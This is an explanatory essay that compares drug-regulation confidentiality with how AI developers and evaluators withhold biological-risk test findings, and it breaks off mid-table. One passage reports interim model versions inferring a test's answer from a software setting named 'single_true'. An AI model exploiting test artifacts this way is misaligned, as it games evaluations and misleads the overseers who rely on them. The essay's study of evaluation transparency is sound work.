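# Where drug-regulation confidentiality fails as a model for withheld AI-biology findings

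## What does drug regulation keep secret, and why copy it?

Before a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, it must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. The company submits a dossier, the full file of its trial and manufacturing data. FDA reviewers read the whole file, but the public can read only part of it. Much of the rest is confidential commercial information, which is business information that a regulator holds but may not release because doing so would harm the company. Regulators in Europe and Canada work in broadly the same way, though they publish more.

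Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) seem to have a similar disclosure problem. They test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, then publish some results and withhold others because the details might be dangerous. Outsiders have to take part of the developers' conclusions on trust. Drug regulation can look like a precedent, since patients take pills every day based on evidence they will never read. How good a precedent it is depends on what the FDA keeps confidential and why.

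### A dossier's path through the FDA

Secrecy starts before there is a dossier, when a company files an investigational new drug (IND) application to test a new compound on people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), the FDA does not disclose even that the application exists unless someone has already made that public.

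If the trials go well, the company files a new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Content and format of an NDA* (2021), an application for a new chemical entity generally contains an index, a summary, five or six technical sections, tables of patient data, case report forms, samples of the drug and the proposed labeling. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the FDA may refuse an application that omits, without explanation, a study the applicant sponsored or other pertinent information it received from any source. Study reports must also give enough detail about design, conduct and analysis for a reviewer to evaluate them critically.

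*FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of the code), gives the FDA 180 days to review an application and send either an approval letter or a "complete response letter", which is in effect a rejection with reasons. The timetables the FDA has agreed with industry often run longer. Under the eCFR's current rules on applications, the FDA may share the company's summary at this stage with members of its advisory committees, the panels of outside experts it consults on difficult cases.

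Under 21 CFR 314.430, the information the public can get depends on the stage the drug application has reached.

| Stage | Open to the public | Still closed |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Nothing, as a rule. If the application is already public knowledge, the commissioner may release a summary of selected data, for instance for an open committee meeting | The rest of the file |
| At approval | Summaries of the safety and effectiveness data; study protocols, unless they contain trade secrets or confidential commercial information; adverse reaction reports without names; correspondence between the FDA and the company, after redaction | Full study reports that nobody has yet made public |
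| After a later trigger | All safety and effectiveness data, on request, barring extraordinary circumstances | Manufacturing methods, production and sales figures, quantitative formulas |

The triggers in the last row include the end of all work toward approval, a final refusal after every appeal, and the withdrawal of an approval. For a successful drug, the trigger that matters is the date on which the FDA approves, or could approve, the first generic copy. The science is the same on that day, but a competitor may now sell the drug, so the data have lost much of their commercial value. Manufacturing methods usually keep their commercial value, so they stay confidential.

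### The legal grounds

The FDA's stated default is openness. The eCFR's *Policy on disclosure of Food and Drug Administration records* requires the agency to give the public "the fullest possible disclosure" consistent with personal privacy, property rights in commercial information and the need for frank internal discussion.

The main legal ground for keeping dossiers secret is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, the statute under which anyone may request federal records. The exemption covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that a person has given to the government. The FDA's own version, 21 CFR 20.61, defines a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used in making goods and has a direct link to production. Confidential commercial information is a wider category, covering valuable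 data that is used in a business and is "of a type customarily held in strict confidence". The legal test therefore depends on how the owner treats the information, and nobody has to show that releasing it would harm a patient. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court also declined to require proof of substantial competitive harm.

Patient privacy is a second, separate ground for confidentiality. Under 21 CFR 20.63, the FDA deletes names and other identifying details of patients and research subjects before it releases a record, and companies should remove them before they submit it. This rarely keeps a result secret, because readers can understand a trial without knowing who was in it.

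The procedure for applying these grounds also matters for the comparison. A company may mark material as exempt, but the marking lapses after ten years. If someone requests marked records and the FDA thinks it may have to release them, the company has ten working days to object. If the FDA overrules the objection, the company has five more working days to go to court. A requester who is refused can still learn roughly how much the FDA withheld and on what ground, because the refusal letter must state the reasons and ordinarily estimates the amount withheld. The letter must also name the officials who took part in the decision, and the requester then has 90 days to appeal.

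Sharing records with selected outsiders is harder. Under the eCFR's *Uniform access to records*, a record the FDA properly discloses to one member of the public is open to everyone, with exceptions for commercial and personal information. The agency can still show closed records to Congress, other federal departments, state and foreign officials, and its own contractors without making them public.

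The FDA's rules also exempt records from disclosure if the government has classified them in the interest of national defence. The agency can therefore withhold information to protect the public, but that is not the usual reason it keeps a drug dossier confidential.

### Regulators that publish more

Some of this secrecy is a choice. In 2014, the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit, with limited redaction (removal of specified passages). It suspended most of this work in late 2018, around the time of its move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in September 2023. Since 2019, Health Canada has released clinical information after reaching a final decision, for both approved and refused applications. Companies still seek approval from both agencies. It is therefore hard to argue that drug review requires the American practice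 of withholding full trial reports for years.

The FDA has been trying to make one confidential category, its rejection letters, more public. Traditionally, it released these letters only after it had approved the drug, according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*. In July 2025 it put more than 200 of them into a single database, but every letter concerned a drug that the FDA later approved, and most were already public, according to Eglovitch (2025) in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The FDA went further in September 2025, when it released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly.

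The legal basis for that step is uncertain. FDA's *Complete Response Letters* cites the Freedom of Information Act and 21 CFR 314.430, among other provisions, as authority for publishing, and says the agency will first redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information. But section 314.430 generally keeps all data in an application confidential until approval. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), recommended changing regulations to allow release of the letters and noted that a change in statute might also be necessary. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates both the FDA's regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to RAPS's *Expert*, a report from an industry conference.

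In April 2026 the FDA suspended its releases of drug rejection letters after the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for an unnamed client, filed a petition asking for a larger role for companies and full redaction. The agency published another batch on July 10, with 14 letters according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026) and 16 according to BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026). The FDA has also proposed a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and in April then-commissioner Marty Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters' contents. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases seemed to have stopped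 again.

The objections in this dispute have concerned companies' rights and their dealings with the agency. Nobody has argued that a reader could use the letters to hurt people.

### The findings on the AI side

An AI-biology finding is a result about how far an AI system could help someone cause biological harm, or how well its safeguards prevent this. The test that produces it is the counterpart of a drug trial. Many such tests try to measure uplift, the difference between a person's chance of completing a harmful task with an AI system and without it. If 10 in 100 novices could finish a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 25 in 100 could with a model's help, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. A model that answers every question correctly may still give little uplift if its users could have found the answers anyway or if the hard part is the hands-on work.

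AI developers usually report these tests in a system card, a document published at a model's release that describes how it was tested. Cards vary in how much they disclose. The usual argument for leaving things out is that a detailed finding can be an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. For example, a report might describe a particular obstacle that a model helped novices overcome and include the prompts that worked. Those details would help a safety researcher check the result, but they would also show an attacker which obstacle the model could help with and how to ask.

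### The case for copying the drug model

The strongest case for copying drug regulation is that it separates checking from publishing. In ordinary science, researchers publish their methods so that others can look for mistakes. At the FDA, a trained reviewer with no stake in the product sees the complete file, including studies the company might prefer to leave out, and can refuse approval. The public then gets the decision and a summary of the reasons for it. An AI regulator could likewise read every prompt and protocol from a biological test and publish its conclusion about the risk without teaching attackers anything.

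The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of AI companies, considers producing information one of the FDA's main achievements. Companies must hand over large numbers of internal documents, and the agency adds its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts theirs. AI Now says that medicines were once about as opaque as the AI market is today, and that regulation changed this by making companies do the research and document it.

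The power to refuse also changes what companies do long before the regulator decides. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, pointed out that a regulator with a stricter standard than the firm's own gives the firm a reason to run more tests than it otherwise would. The newest drugs tend to bring the biggest profits, so a company will return to the same reviewers with its next product. That gives it good reason not to mislead them about the current one, an incentive that a journal's referees don't give an author.

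Saying that the regulator "sees everything" is a slight exaggeration. Carpenter and Ezell noted that a company can have access to parts of its late-stage trial records that the regulator lacks. Drug review also has well-known problems with unpublished trials, overruled reviewers and dependence on industry fees. Some legal scholars think it is too secretive even for drugs. AI Now cited Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski, who argued in 2021 that the FDA can and should disclose much more of its confidential data. The case for copying drug regulation survives these criticisms because an imperfect reader with legal powers is still much better than none.

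### Who wants an "FDA for AI"

Drug-style approval for AI has been proposed before, and its supporters include people it would regulate. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework that year. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a drug-style approval system, lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, among the public supporters of such regulation. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a study of what AI oversight could learn from the FDA.

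*Certified Safe* borrowed its procedure mostly from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would set itemised requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The proposed secrecy is partly commercial, since the regulator should have strong information security to protect competition and keep its own access.

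Opposition to licensing AI came quickly, much of it from libertarian writers such as Ronald Bailey, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson. Some critics argued that liability suits, professional duties of care and self-regulation could deal with AI harms without a licence. Others, including Neel Guha and colleagues, doubted whether licensing would work for AI at all. AI Now viewed the FDA favourably as an example but also raised doubts. A drug company claims that its product treats a named condition, and a regulator can test that claim against an agreed endpoint. Makers of general-purpose AI seldom claim anything so specific. Medicine also has doctors, insurers and whistleblowers who catch some of what the regulator misses, and AI has few equivalents.

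Both sides have argued mainly about whether a public body should be able to stop a release. Withholding dangerous results raises a narrower issue, and a government could adopt the FDA's way of handling evidence without its veto. But the two are hard to separate, since companies give the FDA their evidence because they need its approval.

### The conditions behind approval

Carpenter and Ezell gave the most careful account of what the FDA's method needs in order to work. They defined approval regulation as a regulator making a firm test a product, then using the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The conditions they listed as making this feasible for drugs come down to four.

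Drug regulation depends on having an identifiable product. A drug's molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so thousands of patients' experiences provide evidence about the same product. With AI, further training or new software around a model can alter its risks after the test, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Someone can also steal a model that its developer decided not to release, whereas a failed drug is harmless once it is shelved.

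The risk has to be measurable. Regulators know that drugs can damage the liver, know how to detect the damage, and have statistical models of how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell warned that AI may involve Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them, and may also lead to events that nobody has thought to list. They compared red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The risk of biological misuse may be somewhat easier to assess because experts can at least name the outcome they fear, but they would still need to estimate its probability.

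The drug-regulation model depends on testing being observable. A firm cannot easily run a secret drug trial because it must register the compound with the FDA and work through hospitals, outside scientists and statisticians. An AI developer, however, can run a test on its own computers and tell no one. Carpenter and Ezell described developers as reluctant to share information about their models and inconsistent in documenting them, and warned that some internal tests may leave no detailed record. Without a record, a regulator would have no file to request.

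Finally, the rules have to be enforceable. Much of the FDA's enforcement comes from insurers, who normally will not pay for an unapproved drug. Even so, enforcement is patchy. Carpenter and Ezell cited a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. They saw some hope for enforcing AI rules, because a regulator might be able to track the computing power used in large training runs, but they considered countries with laxer rules a serious gap.

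They judged enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk to be the greatest obstacles, but were careful not to call them permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and parts of the science it relies on developed alongside it.

### What the comparison takes for granted

Their conditions concern approval as a whole. Applied to secrecy alone, they identify things that a drug reviewer can usually assume but a reviewer of AI-biology findings cannot.

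One important difference is the purpose of the secrecy. Drug confidentiality protects the developer, who has had its reward by the time generic copies arrive, so the FDA can release the trial data then. Withholding a working method for getting dangerous help from a model protects the public, and there is no similar date when it can be released.

Drug reviewers also learn of their mistakes. If they approve a drug that damages the liver, patients fall ill and doctors can report it, even if no one outside the agency has read the dossier. An evaluator who wrongly clears an AI model might hear of no problems for years and would have no way to tell whether the decision was right. It is unclear whether anything short of an attack would reveal the mistake.

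Confidential evidence is also easier to trust when the methods behind it are old and stable, because outsiders who cannot see the data can still judge the kind of test used. A drug molecule does not change between trial and sale, and a good liver test stays reliable. But AI models and the methods for testing them can both change within months, so a sound verdict may go out of date while the evidence for it is still confidential.

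This arrangement depends on someone having the power to inspect what is kept secret. An FDA reviewer can ask for a missing study and hold up the drug until it arrives. For an AI-biology finding, we need to ask who may demand the full record and what that person can do if the developer refuses.

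## What do AI biology evaluations withhold, and who decides?

The developer of an AI model usually decides first what the public may learn from its biology tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it withheld the details of one test from everyone outside the testing group. The company had invited two experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without biological safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quoted OpenAI's explanation that publishing the findings could draw attention to harmful biological insights. OpenAI instead published the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

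The reason for withholding the ideas themselves is easy to accept. But in the passage Turner quoted, OpenAI also left out how many prompts the experts tried, how long they spent, and how they judged whether an idea was new. Those details seem unlikely to help an attacker, and without them a reader cannot tell a thorough search from a brief one.

### A system card and an independent report

Developers describe most of their biology tests more fully than this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for an earlier model, covers several tests for "Critical" biological capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. One test used SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The model received laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations and had to predict the rest. OpenAI scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always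 guessing the average. It set 0.60 as the score that would suggest a worrying capability, and Astra scored 0.40. In another test, the model had to predict how readily three bat coronaviruses would enter cells through 35 mammalian versions of a receptor. The threshold was 0.75, and the best score was 0.45.

OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds are difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but its descriptions of these tests omit the experts' individual answers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 0.60 was close to a consensus or a compromise between widely differing views.

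SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an outside view. SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It works as an independent evaluator, which means it tests a model from outside the developer and controls its own analysis. It received access on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on November 13, four days before the release. Its public summary appeared on December 2, with a longer technical report that covers the methods and limitations.

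| Item | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra's Critical-level biology tests | SecureBio's public summary on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Below OpenAI's threshold on each test | Highly capable, but no distinct step change from earlier models |
| Scores | One or two figures per test, usually beside an earlier model's | Scores on knowledge tests and multi-step tasks, plus refusal rates |
| Sample sizes | Numbers of mutations, proteins or tasks | At least ten runs per model on the main virology test |
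| Elicitation (the prompts, tools and settings used to get the best performance) | Data and tools given to the model, and results for a version without safeguards | Versions tested and safeguards active; detailed methods are in the technical report |
| Example items | Tasks described in words; laboratory data unpublished | Tests described in words |
| Transcripts | A flaw that OpenAI found by reading them | A pattern of behaviour, described in general terms |
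| Reasoning from result to decision | Thresholds and a brief account of how OpenAI chose them | Comparison with human experts and earlier models; the release decision was OpenAI's |

Some of these omissions keep the test valid. If a developer publishes the laboratory data, a later model may train on them and appear to predict results that it has memorised. Drug trials do not have this problem, because publishing results does not change how a patient's liver processes a drug.

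The lack of transcripts is more serious. One OpenAI test asked the model to pick the working protein binder from five candidates, without telling it that only one worked. OpenAI retired the test partly because its staff noticed in the transcripts that some interim versions had inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". Astra still scored 0%, so nobody could have spotted the flaw from the score alone.

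A second published account can at least expose errors in a developer's summary. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gave the model a score of 0.728 on SecureBio's test of evading DNA-synthesis companies' screening, the highest SecureBio had observed at the time. SecureBio later published the same figure in its own report on the next model, so readers can check that OpenAI described this unfavourable result accurately.

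### The industry's reporting tiers

In March 2025, an *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed three tiers for deciding which details should be public. The proposal was based on discussions with experts and among the Forum's member firms.

Public reports would give the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. A report on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, would also include one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. A second tier, for trusted networks such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers, would add full threat models (descriptions of how an attack might unfold), in-depth methods and detailed interpretation of the results. Only the developer, the evaluator and,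 where appropriate, national security officials would have access to specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets.

The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model for testing. Many wanted them published, because a weak result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Others worried that the same information would help people misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum put the details in the second tier and suggested publishing something vaguer, such as the number of hours spent.

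The tier can also depend on the result. Some experts argued that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since outsiders need to check that the testers looked properly. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This makes some sense, because a company that admits its model is dangerous is speaking against its commercial interest, so readers have less reason to suspect it of exaggerating.

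But that admission makes the claim that the safeguards will hold more important. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel one. It released the Fable version for general use with additional biological safeguards. The public can more or less trust the finding about known weapons, but their safety then depends on those safeguards. The most informative evidence about a safeguard is a list of ways around it, which the Forum's scheme puts in the most restricted tier.

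The Forum allowed a developer to share a vulnerability more widely once it had fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. Similarly, SecureBio's report disclosed a weakness in an early version's refusals after OpenAI had supplied a corrected version.

### The STREAM checklist

The Forum's tiers are general recommendations, and a developer can follow them while leaving out details that readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), published that August after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, sets a more exact standard. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse, and its checklist has 28 entries in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

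The STREAM standard rates only how a test is reported, so a developer could describe a poor test in full and still score well.

In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommended that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that party. This comes closer than anything in the Forum's tiers to how the FDA separates checking from publishing. The main difference is that STREAM is voluntary, so a developer can choose not to ask a third party to look.

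Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, tested the STREAM standard on three reports from the previous spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which came out after the reports. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the results probably overstate how good the industry's reporting was at the time.

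For most of the tests, two of the researchers separately marked each entry as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied by the published account. Only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. If a company said it had omitted details because they were sensitive, the researchers gave credit when a third party had vouched for those details.

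Some entries are alternatives, such as the separate questions for human and automated grading, and Reed and colleagues used a total of 23 in their summary. Of these, 16 were partly satisfied by at least one report, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and no test in Google DeepMind's report met more than five.

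No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues singled out three of these: an example question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without that statement, a reader cannot tell whether any result would have changed it.

Leaving out details that seem minor can also change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which the model chose a single answer. SecureBio later ran a harder version, with slightly different questions, in which the model had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that did not show up in the easier format. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with other Gemini models but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added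 expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. An attacker would have learned nothing from the test format or the experts' scores.

### Can outsiders interpret the results?

The research organisation Epoch AI had reached a harsher conclusion in June 2025. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at eight AI companies and found that readers usually could not know what a test measured unless it was a benchmark with public questions and methods. Ho and Berg found no information on whether four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested for biological risk.

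Their main example was an Anthropic trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Participants using only the internet scored 25% on average. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, which would be a score of 125%. That would make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. It also had not published the marking scheme, which might have been sensitive.

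Ho and Berg accepted that information hazards explained some omissions but thought this was "unlikely to be the full story", since many missing details looked harmless. They pointed out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. They still largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but objected that the published tests could neither establish the danger nor rule it out.

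OpenAI's 2026 cards are better on some of these points. In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that the company used predetermined thresholds internally and urged it to publish more about them. The GPT-6 Astra card gives a numerical threshold for each of the Critical-level tests discussed above and identifies who helped choose it, so readers can dispute specific thresholds. OpenAI also described the tasks concretely enough for a reader to picture a question, listed the kinds of software the model could use in one of them, and explained the faults that led it to drop two older tests.

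OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative", so crossing one need not change the verdict, and some newer tests have no threshold yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a simulation by Sequitur Research in which the model had to plan and carry out weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. According to the passages Turner quoted, nobody has yet settled what result would be concerning. Another new test, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Publishing that number is useful because it shows readers why a small change in the score may not mean much.

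In its cards, OpenAI published thresholds, sample sizes and design faults for tests of its most capable models, which weakens the idea that safety requires vague reporting. The cards are not enough to conclude that the whole industry has improved.

### SecureBio's rules for redaction

An independent evaluator also has to decide what to withhold. SecureBio's principles for every assessment build on AEF-1, a standard for independent testing from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes SecureBio. SecureBio helped to write the standard and says it fulfils it through its rules on access, conflicts of interest, autonomy, transparency and sensitive information.

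SecureBio first asks for versions of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and for others without safety filters or safety training. It states in its report which versions it received and when, and whether the access was too limited for a sound judgment. It also discloses its funding, which must never depend on the results.

SecureBio then chooses the methods and writes its own analysis. Before publication it sends the report to the developer, who may point out confidential business information. SecureBio can withhold material on two grounds:

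- The material is an information hazard. SecureBio decides this by checking whether it falls within BioTIER's refusal set, a collection of hazardous biology questions that models ought to refuse, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both.
- The material is protected intellectual property.

The developer has no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable or for showing how the model performed. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

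That last rule is useful and takes little effort to follow. Suppose a report withholds a prompt that got past a safeguard. If SecureBio says the prompt supports the published conclusion, readers can rely on that conclusion with some confidence, and if it warns that the missing material matters, they know to be more cautious. Readers learn something about the hidden evidence in both cases, though they still have to trust SecureBio's judgment.

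The two grounds correspond roughly to protecting the public and protecting the company, which raise different problems. SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by also keeping some material private to protect the integrity of its tests. It withholds a set of questions from everyone outside the organisation and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. Developers get overall statistics so that they cannot train a model to pass particular questions.

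SecureBio's rules limit what a developer can do to a report, but they don't require a developer to commission one. The developer also controls how long the testers have. SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5, April 2 to April 9, 2026. SecureBio can complain publicly about inadequate access or turn down the work, but it cannot delay a release as an FDA reviewer can.

### California's redaction clause

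Developers' own policies can cover redaction too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among recent changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can revise its own policy but must comply with a statute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

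Section 22757.12(f) allows a developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law lists trade secrets and public safety together and attaches the same duties to both. Unlike SecureBio, the developer does not have to tell readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can often leave an awkward detail out of the summary instead of redacting it, and then it has no gap in the text to explain.

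California's SB 53 sets out no procedure for contesting a redaction. When the FDA refuses a request for a record, it gives written reasons, and the requester can appeal. Someone reading a redacted AI report gets the developer's description of what was removed but has no comparable right to have the redaction reviewed. The developer does not have to file the unredacted text with the state. The law also exempts from public-records requests the assessments of risk from internal use that developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

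The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to publish a compliant document. An unjustified redaction could presumably count as such a failure, and a lawsuit might reveal the hidden text. But only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and first needs some reason to suspect that the developer improperly hid something.

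The developer's own safety staff are the people most likely to know whether a redaction is misleading. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee who has read the full biology results could therefore challenge a misleading redaction if they are willing to report their employer.

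## Does it matter whether secrecy protects a company or the public?

California's SB 53 treats a redaction that protects trade secrets much like one that protects the public. The FDA's rules suit trade secrets well, but several would work badly for prompts that draw out dangerous biological advice.

### Six differences

| Question | Commercial secrecy | Hazard-based secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt by a leak? | The company and its investors | People with no connection to the company |
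| Who may waive the secrecy? | The company | Nobody can consent for everyone at risk, though a government comes closest |
| Does it lapse with time? | Usually, as the product ages | Not on any fixed date, and the danger may grow |
| Can money make up for a leak? | Largely | Not if many people die |
| Which part of a report is most sensitive? | Often the headline result | Usually the working details |
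| Who can safely read it? | Almost anyone who won't pass it to a competitor | Only people unlikely to misuse it or pass it on, who may include competitors |

Who can waive secrecy determines which decisions need checking. A drug company can publish its own trial data whenever it likes, and the main worry is that it will publish too little. An AI developer may also be legally free to publish a dangerous set of prompts, but the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it, so someone needs to check decisions to publish as well as decisions to withhold. Lewis, Millett and colleagues pointed out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that biologists have strong reasons to share too much. Funders increasingly require open data, and universities seldom give tenure for unpublished work.

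Commercial secrets lose value on a fairly predictable schedule, but hazards are less predictable. A prompt becomes harmless if the developer fixes the weakness it exploited or retires the model. But Lewis and colleagues warned that information can become more dangerous, for instance when a laboratory technique it depends on gets much cheaper. A hazard-based redaction therefore needs a review date, and an automatic release date could be a mistake.

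A promise of confidentiality works better when the harm from a leak can be compensated. If a consultant leaks a drug company's secret, the company can sue, and a court can estimate the lost sales. The threat of that lawsuit keeps most consultants quiet. If a leaked AI-biology finding led to a biological attack, no court could fully compensate the victims, and investigators might never trace the attack to the leak. A confidentiality agreement is still worth having for such findings, but it can't be the main protection.

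The two kinds of secrecy also differ in who can safely read the material. A drug dossier would hurt the company most in the hands of a rival manufacturer, while a patient could read most of it without doing the company any harm. With an AI-biology finding, a rival developer's safety team may be among the most useful readers, since its own model could have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed middle tier, meant for trusted sharing, included other developers.

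The risk from an unknown reader depends on what that person could do with the information. Lewis and colleagues noted that the same fact can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless to give a would-be terrorist who lacks the equipment to use it. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they probably know the easy facts already, so defenders may as well have them too. Publishing even an easy insight can be risky if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have reached it alone. This second case is often the relevant one for AI-biology findings, since the tests often measure help to novices.

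### Data, ideas and attention

Different kinds of information need different kinds of protection. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies risks partly by the form in which information is communicated, and three of its categories are particularly useful here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an AI-biology report, the clearest example would be a transcript in which a model corrects someone's failed laboratory procedure. An editor can usually remove the hazard by cutting the passage.

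An idea hazard can be dangerous without technical details. Bostrom's example was the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that a suitably prepared developer needs. Proof that something is possible can also encourage others to attempt it. OpenAI invited two experts to look for new biological threats with GPT-6.2 Astra, and any good ideas they found would have been idea hazards. Removing the technical details might achieve little, because one sentence could still give the idea away.

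An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm, so a report that picks out the most promising one saves the attacker work. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) gives the example of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. After scientists published methods for assembling the virus, media coverage spelled out what those methods made possible and spread the information much further.

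Redaction is a poor remedy for an attention hazard and can cause one. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. For example, a reader who sees a virus's name above a blacked-out page learns which virus worried the testers. Lewis and colleagues similarly noted that when secrecy is imposed late, a public argument over whether to release something also advertises it. They recommended deciding how to handle likely hazards before doing the work. For an AI evaluation, the developer and testers could agree on a disclosure plan before anyone knows the result.

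### An invented report, layer by layer

Suppose an AI developer recruits 120 novices and gives them a harmless laboratory task that stands in for part of a dangerous one. Sixty may use only the internet, and the other 60 may also use the developer's AI model. Nine people in the internet group finish the task (15%), compared with 18 in the model group (30%), so the uplift is 15 percentage points. The developer had set its threshold for dangerous uplift at 20 points before the test, so it reports that the model is below the threshold.

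| Layer of the report | Contents | Commercial reason to hide it | Hazard reason to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Below the danger threshold | Strong if the verdict is bad | Usually weak |
| Score | 30% with the model, 15% without | Strong if the score is bad | Usually weak |
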